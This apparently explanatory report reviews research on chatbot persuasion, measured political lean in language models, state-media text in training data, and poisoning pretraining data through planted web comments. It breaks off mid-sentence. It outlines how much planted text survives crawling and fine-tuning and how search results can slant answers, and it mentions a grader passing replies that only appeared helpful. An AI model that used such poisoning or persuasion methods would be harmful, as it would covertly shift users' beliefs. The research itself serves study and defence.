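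Imitation did seem to work in a smaller experiment. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) took an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with most of its refusals removed and trained it in three stages. They first fine-tuned it on conspiracy websites, because it still refused to write persuasively on request, and then on persuasive arguments. The last stage was *preference optimisation*, which adjusts a model to favour the better of two answers, here the argument that had changed readers' opinions more. Then 835 Americans read either neutral texts or short texts on ten issues written by GPT-4 or by the model at one of these stages, and rated their opinions before and after each text.

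On the study's rating scale, opinion moved by an average of 0.103 after the first stage of training, 0.178 after the second and 0.185 after the third. Neutral text moved it by 0.056 and GPT-4 by 0.055. Persuasive fine-tuning increased the effect by 0.30 standard deviations, and preference optimisation added no detectable gain. The standard deviation is the spread of people's changes of opinion, averaged over ten issues. The 0.30 can't be compared with the 0.36 that Velez and colleagues reported for one conversation, because they used a different measure of spread.

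The two findings about imitation are compatible because the models started from such different points. In the UK trials, a competent chatbot imitated conversations that similar chatbots had produced, so it had little to learn. Dalmiere and colleagues started from a model that had just learned to write like conspiracy websites, so the second stage may mostly have repaired the damage from the first. No group in their study read texts from the original model, or from a model with only the persuasive training, so we can't tell whether it did. The third stage used the same collection of arguments as the second, which may be why it added so little.

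Dalmiere and colleagues' result for GPT-4 deserves less weight. In the UK trials, a single 200-word message by GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 percentage points without a conversation. Their own second analysis, which allowed for participants' starting attitudes, put GPT-4 well ahead of the neutral text, by 0.127 for a typical participant. That is hard to reconcile with the near-identical averages. They hadn't preregistered the study, and the data violated several assumptions of the analysis they had planned.

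### Instructions and personal data

The eight strategies in the UK trials came mostly from research on how people persuade one another. One was to concentrate on facts and evidence. Others were to tell stories, to show that similar people agreed, to appeal to the listener's own moral values, or to ask about the listener's views at length before arguing, a technique called deep canvassing. One drew on parliamentary debates, and another described all the techniques and let the model choose. The last was only a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible.

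Instructing the model to supply information worked best, with an effect of 10.60 percentage points compared with 8.34 for the basic instruction, a 27% improvement. Based on the fitted line for model size, achieving the same gain with a larger model would take nearly 30 times as much compute. The next best strategy gained 1.37 percentage points over the basic instruction, while moral appeals and deep canvassing did significantly worse than no strategy. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that they tested these strategies only with chatbots. Patient listening may work better from a person, especially if people see a machine as less capable of empathy.

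Personal information added much less. The researchers put the participant's initial rating and written explanation into the prompt. They also tried fine-tuning and reward models that used both, along with nine other details such as age, party and political knowledge. On average, personalisation added 0.43 percentage points to an effect of 8.5 percentage points, and no version added more than 1 percentage point.

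Other studies report larger benefits from personalisation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) contrasts the UK result with a 2024 study by Matz and colleagues, in which messages matched to a reader's psychological profile persuaded significantly better than generic ones. Dalmiere and colleagues cite a finding by Salvi and colleagues that personalisation raised the odds of persuasion by 81.2%. But as Dalmiere and colleagues describe it, that figure compares GPT-4 given personal data with a human given none, so it combines the effect of the data with any difference between the model and a person.

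Personalisation can help only if different arguments work best on different people. Suppose one argument moves young people by 10 points and older people by 8, and a second moves young people by 8 and older people by 10. In an audience split evenly between young and old, using either argument on everyone gains 9 points, and matching the argument to the listener gains 10. If the first argument works better on both groups, matching adds nothing. The UK result suggests that most people respond to much the same arguments. It also understates how far a chatbot adapts to its listener, because even a chatbot without a profile of the participant answers their objections.

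### Does the number of claims explain the gains?

Hackenburg and colleagues think that the successful prompts and training methods both worked largely by getting the model to make more factual claims. They measured this as *claim density*, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation, whether true or false. "Nurses' pay has fallen since 2010" counts as a claim, but "nurses deserve better" doesn't. GPT-4o counted the claims, and its counts correlated strongly (0.87) with those of professional fact-checkers.

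The strategies that produced more claims also moved opinion further, by an estimated 0.30 percentage points (pp) for each extra claim (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38). Differences in claim density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all the randomised conditions, and for 75% among the commercial models. To estimate the effect of the best combination of model, training, prompt and personalisation, the researchers used a statistical model to select the 500 conversations with the highest predicted effects. The measured effect in these conversations was 15.9 pp, compared with 9.4 pp for the average conversation, and the chatbot made 22.5 claims instead of 5.6. At 0.30 pp each, the 16.9 extra claims would account for about 5.1 pp of the 6.5 pp difference.

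The reward model added only 1.15 claims per conversation to the open models. By the same arithmetic, that should have raised persuasion by about 0.35 percentage points, but persuasion rose by 2.32. Most of that gain must have come from something other than the number of claims, perhaps from better-chosen claims.

The number of claims may also not fully explain the difference in persuasion, because the researchers randomly assigned instructions but not claims. An instruction to supply facts also makes replies longer and more orderly, makes the chatbot sound more expert, and leaves less room for stories. Any of these could account for some of the persuasion. Averaging by instruction does avoid another problem, since interested participants may keep the conversation going, and so hear more claims, and also be readier to change their minds.

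A better test varies the chatbot's use of facts and changes as little else as possible. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, ran such a test on belief in conspiracy theories. American participants described a theory they believed, rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, and discussed it with GPT-4. The standard version of the chatbot lowered their confidence by 10.9 points. A version told to inform people without trying to persuade them did about as well, at 11.6 points, but one told to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument lowered confidence by only 3.8.

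Another version, instructed to keep its replies short, used about half as many words and a third fewer claims (17.7 per conversation instead of 26.2) but still lowered confidence by 13.8 points. If each claim lowered confidence by 0.30 points, using 8.5 fewer would have made the short version about 2.6 points less effective than the standard one. The interval for the difference between them runs from 1.5 points less effective to 6.9 points more effective, which excludes a loss that large. Some evidence seems necessary, but adding more doesn't always make a model more persuasive.

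This test has its own weaknesses. The chatbot without facts told many more stories, so the two chatbots differed in more than their use of facts. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) point out in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that forbidding a model to use facts may make its replies worse in general. Evidence may also count for less in opinions about tax or immigration, which depend partly on values, than in beliefs about whether a conspiracy happened, which is a factual question.

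In a test on political issues, part of their 2026 contest with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues had one group of participants talk to AI models whose replies averaged 55 words instead of 294 and arrived after about a minute and a half instead of almost at once. The number of claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the persuasive effect fell by 4.2 percentage points. That is a loss of 0.17 percentage points per claim removed, little more than half the earlier estimate, and part of the loss may be due to the shorter, slower replies themselves. Participants' ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned fell by almost 12 points out of 100, while their ratings of how well understood they felt and how much they enjoyed the chat fell by about half as much.

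Hackenburg and colleagues do not establish why making more claims would make a model more persuasive. Each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include an argument that suits a particular listener, or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case. The second explanation fits poorly with the small benefit of personalisation, because a profile of the listener should help a model find the right argument, unless models are bad at using profiles.

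### Is persuasion easy to train?

Four years before the UK trials appeared in *Science*, the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes argued in *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021) that persuasion would be one of the easier skills to train. Developers can get the feedback they need for training quickly and cheaply by asking people what they think as soon as a chat ends. At $20 an hour, $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute conversations. Teaching a model to explain things correctly is harder, because someone who knows the subject has to check each explanation. The same effort would therefore improve a model's persuasiveness more than its accuracy. Barnes added that developers could make models more persuasive without intending to. If companies train assistants on customers' approval, the assistants may learn to give people good arguments for what they already think.

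The UK results support the point about cost. The reward model used 56,283 conversations, less than 0.2% of Barnes's 30 million, and made a small open model about 50% more persuasive. At $20 an hour, the chat time for those conversations would cost about $190,000.

But easily collected feedback didn't guarantee progress. Neither fine-tuning on the most successful conversations nor the preference optimisation of Dalmiere and colleagues produced a measurable gain, and the reward model barely helped the commercial models that most people use. Barnes also guessed that persuading most people would depend more on standard tactics, rhetorical flourish, and a show of empathy and shared identity than on carefully thought-out argument. In the UK trials, however, facts and evidence persuaded people more than storytelling or moral appeals did.

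The distinction between convincing and correct has held up better. Using the reward model slightly lowered the share of accurate claims, as one would expect when it scores only persuasion. However, checking claims has become easier since 2021. Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to rate all 466,769 claims in their conversations, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. A developer could now reward each claim's accuracy as well as persuasion, though it would still take an expert to notice that a set of true claims leaves out the most important one.

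Barnes also gave a reason to doubt the argument: what people report right after a chat may not last or reflect what they really believe. The reward model learned from such reports, so its success doesn't show that the same method could train a model to change opinions for months. That would require slower and more expensive feedback.

### How commercial models compare

In a 2026 comparison, Chen and colleagues tested seven commercial models on 19,145 Americans. The study covered two issues, a $15 federal minimum wage and lower state college fees for immigrants without legal status. It reports results as the share of people who ended up on the chatbot's side, not as points on a 0 to 100 scale.

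In the first experiment, run in August 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 did best on both issues. Grok 4 came last on immigration, and GPT-4.1 came last on the minimum wage. In the second, run in November, the chatbot always argued against the participant's existing view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 led with an average of 18.7 points, followed by GPT-5 (15.6), Gemini 3 (14.7) and Grok 4 (11.8).

Some of these gaps are unreliable. On the minimum wage, where the second experiment's estimates are most precise, Claude led Grok by 6.0 points, about three times the standard error of the difference. Claude's lead over GPT-5 was 2.2 points, about one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

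The instructions mattered at least as much as the brand. Half the conversations used the information instruction from the UK trials, word for word, and half used a plain request to persuade. These are the averages for the second experiment, in percentage points of people:

| Model | Plain request | Information instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
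| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

GPT-5 was the most persuasive model with the plain request and the least persuasive with the information instruction. The standard errors are large, between 2.3 and 5.4 points, partly because effects varied so much between issues and between arguing for and against a policy. But GPT-4.1 also did worse with the information instruction in the first experiment, at 12.7 points instead of 17.1, so the drop is probably real. The drop is surprising because GPT-4.5 and the newer GPT-4o had gained more from this instruction in the UK trials than the older GPT-4o did.

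To look for reasons, Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate the text of 4,790 conversations for ten habits, then compared the ratings with how far each participant's opinion had moved. Citing sources, evidence and numbers had no association with persuasion. Suggesting an action, such as phoning a state representative or signing a petition, had the strongest association. GPT-5 did this unusually often when given the plain request, and the information instruction may have made it do so less. The causation could also run the other way, since a chatbot may suggest a petition once the person has started to agree.

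This finding weakens the idea that telling any model to use more facts will make it more persuasive. It doesn't flatly contradict the UK result on claim density, because a chatbot can make thirty factual claims without naming a source, and a 1-to-5 rating for the use of evidence is much coarser than a count.

Newer models also make far more factual claims than most of those in the UK trials. The models in the 2026 contest by Hackenburg and colleagues, which included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, made about 37 claims per conversation, compared with an average of 5.6 in 2025 and 22.5 in the most persuasive conversations of that year. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports nearly three times as many claims per message as the 2025 average, most of them accurate. But persuasion hasn't risen in proportion. The 2026 models moved opinion by 13.9 pp, compared with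 10.6 pp for the information instruction in the earlier trials. This comparison is loose because the 2026 conversations were longer and covered ten issues that champion debaters had chosen as the easiest to argue.

The ranking of companies is unsettled, as is the role of facts. Claude Opus 4.6 consistently performed best in the contest, which fits the lead that Chen and colleagues found for earlier Claude models. But for political opinions, the contest used only the information strategy, and Claude came first and GPT-5 last under that instruction in Chen and colleagues' second experiment.

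## Which political side do chatbots lean to, and who can shift it?

In most persuasion trials, researchers tell the chatbot which side to argue, but ordinary users often just ask whether a policy works or what a party stands for. Any slant in the answer then comes from the system itself. A model's *political lean* is a consistent tendency to favour one side when nobody has told it to. Most tests in English find a lean to the left, but its size depends greatly on the test. Developers, operators, governments and outsiders can all try to shift the lean, though some have much easier ways to do it.

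### How researchers measure a lean

The oldest way to measure a chatbot's political lean is to give it a political questionnaire. The Political Compass Test has 62 propositions, each with four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". It converts the answers into two scores, one from left to right on economics and one from libertarian to authoritarian on social questions. Gurgurov and colleagues gave the test to seven open models in 14 languages, wording the request to answer in 11 ways. In all three model families, the larger versions scored further toward the libertarian left.

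The questions can bias the result. One proposition is that if globalisation is inevitable, it should mainly serve humanity, not the interests of multinational companies. Many conservatives would agree, but agreeing moves the score to the left.

The language of the questions and the format of the answers also affect which way a model leans. Nearly every model tended to give strongly libertarian-left answers to questions in English, but the smaller of two models called Aya Expanse gave firmly authoritarian-right answers in Turkish. Gurgurov and colleagues describe an experiment by Paul Röttger and others in which two older models gave more right-leaning libertarian answers when they could reply freely than when they had to pick an option.

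These shifts follow from next-token prediction, because a new wording or language changes how likely each answer is. The answers are also partly random, so the same question may get "agree" one time and "disagree" the next.

To average out such accidents, Ceron and colleagues put 239 policy statements from European voting-advice websites to each model. They used six versions of every statement, including a negated one and one with the opposite meaning. They combined each version with 12 instructions and drew 30 answers to each combination, or 2,160 answers per statement. A model that always takes the same side scores 1 or −1, and one that keeps switching sides scores near 0. A score near 0 may therefore mean that the model is inconsistent rather than moderate. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) similarly suggests that the smallest models may often appear centrist on the Political Compass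 because they respond weakly to the content of the questions.

*Paired prompts* test whether a model helps both political sides equally well, instead of asking for its opinions. The tester requests the same piece of work from two opposing perspectives, such as an essay defending the Democrats' health policy and another defending the Republicans', and compares the replies. If one essay has three detailed paragraphs and the other has a few bullet points, the model has favoured a side without stating an opinion. A model could write two equally good essays and still give left-leaning answers to a questionnaire.

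A third method asks users to judge. In 2025 the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall showed about 10,000 Americans the answers of 24 models to 30 political questions. Both Republicans and Democrats saw most of the models as leaning left. Such ratings measure the slant people perceive, which is what matters for public trust. But readers may mistake an unwelcome fact for slant, and they can't easily notice what an answer leaves out.

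### Results from the laboratories and from outsiders

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025) describes a comparison of replies to 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, mostly from American politics, with tasks ranging from persuasive essays to funny stories. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the replies. The main score, *even-handedness*, is roughly the share of pairs in which both sides got equally deep, engaged and well-supported help. Anthropic has since reported scores for newer Claude models, in April 2026 and in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards.

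| Model | Date of report | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | November 2025 | 97% |
| Grok 4 | November 2025 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | November 2025 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | November 2025 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | November 2025 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | November 2025 | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | April 2026 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 95% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | September 2026 | 94.9% |
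| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | 98.3% |

Anthropic used Claude as the judge in its 2025 comparison of Claude with other models, which invites suspicion, although Claude didn't come first. Anthropic also had GPT-5 grade a sample, and the two graders agreed on 92% of pairs, compared with 85% agreement in a similar exercise with human graders. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, Claude and GPT-5 differed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply sounded helpful and neutral but hadn't done what the user asked.

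A bigger problem with the 2025 ranking is that the models ran under different conditions. Claude had a system prompt instructing it to be even-handed, and Grok and Llama had their own system prompts, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none. The September 2026 figures for Mythos come from runs without a system prompt, so they better reflect the model itself. The rise from 94.9% to 98.3% means the number of lopsided pairs fell from about 69 to about 23. Most of the improvement came on requests for humorous political stories and requests to convince the user of a position. Mythos 5.1 also refused less often, 2.1% of the time compared with 5.1%. Anthropic occasionally revises the test, so small differences between reports mean little.

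None of these percentages shows which side got the worse treatment. OpenAI's test gives a hint about direction. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) used about 500 questions on 100 topics, each phrased in five ways from emotionally liberal to emotionally conservative. GPT-5 graded the answers for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's slant
- stating political opinions as the model's own
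- covering one side more fully
- refusing without good reason

On a bias scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better, the older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and GPT-5 reduced bias by about 30%. The models showed little bias on neutral questions and more on emotionally charged ones. Charged liberal questions made the answers less objective than charged conservative ones did. That asymmetry is compatible with a left lean, but it could also mean that the models were more willing to agree with liberal users.

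OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real responses show signs of political bias. The figure is small partly because most responses aren't about politics. If 1% of them were, up to one in a hundred political responses could be biased.

Outside researchers have mostly found larger differences, in part because they looked beyond English. *Clash of Languages* (November 2026) applies Anthropic's grading criteria to prompts in several languages and reports that political neutrality shifts with the language. It compares how often a model refuses or hedges when arguing for and against the same position, so it can show which side is treated better. Anthropic acknowledges that its test didn't assess international political contexts, and OpenAI began with American English. A high score on either company's test is good evidence about American political questions but much weaker evidence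 about Turkish or Polish ones.

### Where the lean comes from

The training data also lean left. In the samples that Ceron and colleagues classified, there were 1.7 to 2.6 times as many left-leaning documents as right-leaning ones in the pretraining data, and 4.5 to 6.3 times as many in the post-training data. The true imbalance may be greater, because their method misses left-leaning text more often than right-leaning text. They found the same lean in a separate count based on the known slant of news outlets, which they could do for only three of the pretraining datasets.

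The researchers then compared the stances in the data with those of the models. For each of eight policy issues, such as welfare, migration and the environment, they subtracted the number of opposing documents from the number of supporting ones and divided by the total. If 60 documents support a policy and 40 oppose it, the score is 0.2. Across the eight issues, these scores correlated with the models' own at *r* = 0.88 on average, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. The correlation was weakest, at 0.66, for Pythia and its dataset, the Pile. Pythia gave so many invalid answers that this figure could be due to chance.

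The correlation doesn't show that the models lean left because their data do. Each coefficient is calculated from only eight points. The stances in the pretraining datasets are also so similar, with an average correlation of 0.96, that a model would probably match a dataset it wasn't trained on almost as well as its own. And *r* isn't affected by the overall level, so a model could be well to the left of its training data on every issue and still have a high correlation, as long as it was furthest left on the issues where the data were too.

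A shared cause might also explain the match between a model's stance and the web pages it was trained on. If most people who write in English online favour stronger environmental protection, crawled web pages will favour it too, and so, quite possibly, will the people whom developers pay to write and rate example answers. Deleting the pages might then change the model's stance only slightly, because the raters would still reward the same answers. Only retraining on altered data would distinguish the two explanations.

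Olmo 3's lean probably began in pretraining. It is the only model in the study with public data for several stages of training, and it took the same side on each issue before post-training as after it. Its fine-tuning data were more one-sided than its pretraining data on five of the eight issues, but the match between model and data rose only from 0.91 to 0.96. According to Gurgurov and colleagues, Shibani Santurkar and others reported a different pattern in 2023, in which base models leaned conservative on American opinion questions and training on human feedback moved them left. Base models follow instructions poorly, so their questionnaire answers are hard to trust in either study.

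The lean also varies by issue. Most of the models and datasets had almost no consistent stance on law and order. Pythia slightly favoured tighter limits on migration.

A model's political lean also varies with its country of origin. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* compares how models from different regions rate political figures, and finds that the divide between regions largely follows language. Region affects a model's training text, the languages it supports and the rules its developer applies, and outsiders have difficulty separating these influences.

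### Is a lean a fault?

In July 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Fortune (2025) reported on Anthropic's efforts at neutrality in the context of that order and of accusations by David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI. OpenAI and Anthropic accept much of the criticism in principle. OpenAI says ChatGPT shouldn't be biased in any direction, and Anthropic argues that a model which quietly favours one side fails to respect its users' independence.

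Accuracy may explain some of the measured lean, but not all of it. If the evidence clearly supports what one party says, as it does on whether human activity is warming the climate, a model that gives both parties equal credit is wrong. This is consistent with Anthropic's guidelines, under which Claude should be factually accurate and present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. But whether the state should pay for childcare, one of the statements Ceron and colleagues used, depends on what people value as well as on how childcare affects children and wages, so evidence alone can't settle it.

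Ceron and colleagues think that neutrality is unattainable. Giving every opinion an equal hearing would include defences of Nazism, which could violate constitutions or human rights, so somebody has to decide which views to include. They therefore refer to a model's "stances" instead of its "bias", because "bias" implies something to correct, and they ask developers to document their training data instead of trying to balance it. There is also no obvious midpoint, because a position in the centre of American politics may be on the right in Germany, and the centre moves over time.

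This is a good argument against promising perfect neutrality, but a weak one against trying to treat people fairly. Nobody needs to define the political centre to notice that a model wrote a full essay for one side and refused the other. A lean is therefore most clearly a fault when a model gives unequal help with the same task, and newer models have improved on this. It is least clearly a fault when a model states a well-established fact that one party dislikes. Direct questions about values fall between these cases, and the companies have chosen to have their chatbots hold back their opinions. Anthropic, for example, trains Claude to discuss different perspectives on abortion or gun control without offering a view of its own. How much a lean influences users is a separate question, as is chatbots' habit of agreeing with whatever politics the user already has.

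### State media in the training data

The best evidence that an institution can shift a model's political lean through its training data concerns governments, not parties. In *State media control influences large language models* (Nature, May 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues traced text from the Chinese state into training data and then into chatbots' answers. They ran six studies, each covering a gap in the others.

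The first study used two collections of what the researchers call *state-coordinated media*. One held 530,694 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government, and the other held 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of Xi Jinping. The researchers then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset, for documents that shared long strings of words with these articles. More than 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64% of the total and about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so most of the text had spread through copies elsewhere on the web.

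Companies don't disclose what their commercial models trained on, so the second study tested models for traces of state-coordinated media. The researchers picked 20-word phrases typical of that media and gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic the first ten words of each. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the Chinese web. A model is unlikely to complete phrases from text it wasn't trained on.

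The third study is the only one that changes a model's training and measures the result. Llama 2 13B is an open model with little Chinese in its original training data. Waight and colleagues continued its pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese documents:

- news that the government had scripted
- unscripted news from state-controlled media on the same topics and dates
- random web pages from CulturaX that belonged to neither of the other sets

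Each version then went through ordinary post-training in English. The researchers asked each one 144 questions about Chinese politics and compared its answers with those of the model without the extra Chinese text. If the extra text had no effect, the retrained model would give the answer more favourable to the government about half the time. A model trained on only 6,400 scripted articles gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time when the questions were in Chinese.

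The other two sets moved the answers in the same direction, but less. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the version with 64,000 scripted articles answered that it is a democracy, while the version with 64,000 random web pages still answered that it is an autocracy. The effect also appeared in other languages, most strongly in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters with the simplified Chinese of the training text.

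If commercial models learned from the same material, they should be more favourable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English. The fourth study tested this by having nine research assistants compare pairs of GPT-3.5 answers to the same prompt, one given in Chinese and one in English. The answers were unlabelled and translated into a common language. The assistants judged the Chinese-prompted answer more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, they picked it about half the time, as they would by guessing. When a model judged the answers about China instead, the figures were 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o, and 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for Claude Opus, so each company's larger model had the higher figure. Several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but there was no clear pattern for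 Britain or the United States.

The fifth study repeated the comparison with questions that real people had asked, 822 from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. The result was the same, so it doesn't depend on the researchers' choice of questions.

In the sixth study, researchers tested whether China is a special case. They chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language, so that the country's own media probably supply much of what a model learns about its politics in that language. They asked four models roughly 134 questions per country, in both the local language and English. Where the press is less free, the local-language answers tended to be more favourable to the government than the English ones. In the countries with the freest press, the local-language answers were about as favourable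 as the English ones or slightly more critical. Comparisons with Spanish or Chinese instead of English gave similar results.

The cross-country pattern is only a correlation, and countries with free and unfree media differ in other ways. People might write more favorably about their own government in their own language regardless of state media, and fear of punishment can keep criticism off the web without anyone planting praise. The retraining experiment partly addresses this objection, because scripted news had a stronger effect than other state-controlled news about the same events. But it used a small model trained on so little Chinese text that a few thousand documents could matter a lot, and a commercial model may respond less. Outsiders can't check this in GPT-4o because they can't retrain it without state media. The six studies provide strong evidence that state-controlled text shifts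 answers in the direction the state wants, but weaker evidence of how far it shifts them in any particular product.

Most of the commercial models in these tests are now old, but Waight and colleagues have repeated the second, fourth and sixth studies with models from 2026 and found the same main patterns.

Beijing can also influence chatbots more directly, through regulation. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* explains that Chinese regulations require companies to restrict politically sensitive content in their models. Those rules apply to developers in China, but text on the open web can also influence models outside Chinese regulators' control. Waight and colleagues think this influence on foreign models has so far been unintentional. Now that governments know about it, they have a reason to pursue it deliberately.

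Other states publish plenty of material that could have the same effect. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) extracted 118 million state-media articles from a widely used collection of web text. Among the English articles, the share from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. But state media of every kind fell from 0.36% to 0.19% of all English pages over the same period, so the government-controlled share of all English pages rose only from roughly 0.14% to 0.18%. Controlled outlets' share of state-media articles rose steeply after 2024 mainly because independent broadcasters stopped letting crawlers copy their sites. The researchers also applied the 2025 labels to every year, so they counted one large American broadcaster as government-controlled throughout, although it had only just moved into that category.

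The shares are much higher in some smaller languages, at 17.8% of all pages in Uyghur and 7.8% in Belarusian. Government-controlled outlets supply more than half of each share. A chatbot has far fewer alternative sources to learn from in Belarusian than in English.

### Text planted for machines to find

Someone without a national press could try adding text to other people's websites, hoping that crawlers will collect it. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how much of this text would end up in training data by simulating the process on stored copies of web pages rather than live sites. About 3.4% of pages had a comment section. Text extraction preserved 71.9% of the inserted comments, and 5.5% of the pages then passed the quality filters of one open dataset. Multiplying the three gives 0.13% of all pages,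 about twice Wikipedia's share of the same dataset. This estimate may be too high, because websites may have defences against automated posting that the stored copies don't show.

Anyone who plants text in a chatbot's training data also needs its effect to survive later training. Graf and colleagues trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on data with small amounts of text praising one brand over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When this text made up 0.1% of the training tokens, the largest base model preferred the promoted brand in 71.5% of test questions, up from 52.5%. After ordinary supervised fine-tuning, it did so in 54.0%, compared with 51.3% for a model trained without the promotional text. Less of the effect survived fine-tuning in larger models.

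This looks like the opposite of the Chinese result, where the slant survived post-training. The difference may come from how the experiments were set up. Waight and colleagues added their articles at the end of pretraining, to a model trained on little other Chinese text, and then did the post-training in English. Graf and colleagues mixed a very small amount of promotional text into a large English corpus and also fine-tuned in English. If that explanation is right, planted text is a greater danger in languages with little other training text. The brand results may not carry over to politics, however, because a model has already processed millions of political arguments on both sides.

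The best-known suspected attempt is the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Russian news in dozens of languages and attract few human readers. Some researchers suspect that it is aimed at crawlers and chatbots. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the network in about a third of its tests. Maxim Alyukov, Mykola Makhortykh and colleagues tested four chatbots later that year and were more sceptical. They found false claims in 5% of the answers and references to the network's sites in 8%. The references appeared mostly in answers about subjects that reputable outlets had hardly covered.

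NewsGuard had built its tests around stories that the network was spreading, and some of its prompts were leading, so its higher rate is unsurprising. The two results are consistent if the network has little influence on well-reported subjects and more on obscure ones. They also suggest that chatbots' web searches matter at least as much as their training. A chatbot that searches the web can repeat a page published that morning. Li and colleagues found that when they gave a model a question about a territorial dispute along with articles from one country's state media, its answers moved toward that country's claims. English-language articles written for foreigners had the largest effect.

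Companies already pay consultants to make chatbots speak well of their products, and an election campaign could try to do the same for its candidate by publishing material that chatbots' searches are likely to find. Much of that would be ordinary campaigning, like publishing a clear policy page for journalists, but it becomes deceptive when the pages pose as independent sources. There is little public evidence about how often campaigns try this or whether it works. Chatbots' answers about a candidate for local office, about whom few others have written, would seem easier to influence than answers about a president. The companies' bias scores are of limited help here, because OpenAI's test left out answers that rely on web search.

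### Changing the instructions

The people who run a chatbot can shift its political lean by retraining it, and a modest amount of text may be enough. Gurgurov and colleagues describe work by David Rozado, who steered models' answers to political questionnaires by fine-tuning them on limited amounts of politically aligned data. Operators can also change the system prompt, which is quicker than retraining.

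In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to X users who had asked about unrelated topics. xAI said someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. The company reversed the change, began publishing Grok's system prompts and promised closer monitoring.

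Users noticed within hours because the remarks were so out of place. An instruction that affected only answers about one country or candidate would be much harder to spot, since each user sees a few answers and has nothing to compare them with. Published prompts help only if they are the ones in use. Developers can also misjudge changes they make openly and with better motives. Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate images of people after users circulated historically inaccurate ones. Waight and colleagues list this episode among the side effects of companies' interventions after pretraining.

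Businesses that build products on a commercial model can also change its lean. Anthropic's even-handedness standards apply to its own apps, but customers who use its models through the programming interface may configure the models to reflect their own values, within the company's usage rules. A party could legally offer voters an assistant that argues its case. A test score therefore describes a model under the instructions it had during the test. Grok 4 scored 96% for even-handedness in November 2025, six months after the South Africa episode, but xAI could have changed the system prompt used in that test the next day.

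## How far does a conversation with a chatbot move opinion, compared with people and advertisements?

Early AI systems were, on average, no more persuasive than people, according to a 2023 meta-analysis by Huang and Wang that Hackenburg and colleagues cite. Newer models have been more persuasive than both people and advertisements in most direct comparisons, but the size of the lead varies a good deal, and most of the change in opinion fades within months.

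### Voters in three countries

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, tested chatbots that argued for real election candidates. About two months before the 2024 American presidential election, 2,306 people rated their preference on a scale from 0 (Kamala Harris) to 100 (Donald Trump). They also named either the policy issue or the personal quality in a candidate that mattered most to them. Each person then exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot randomly assigned to argue for Harris or Trump, and rated their preference again. Participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) points out.

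Conversations about policy moved people more than conversations about personality, and people who opposed the chatbot's candidate moved more than people who already agreed. In policy conversations, the chatbot for Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her, and the chatbot for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points toward him (Waldron, 2026, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*). Across all participants, the shift was 2 to 3 points (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*).

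A shift on the scale doesn't always change a vote, so Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day. The share choosing the chatbot's candidate rose by about two percentage points. The researchers told participants the study's purpose before election day, to avoid influencing the result, so they have no data on actual votes.

They repeated the experiment before the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland, and on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. The effects were much larger:

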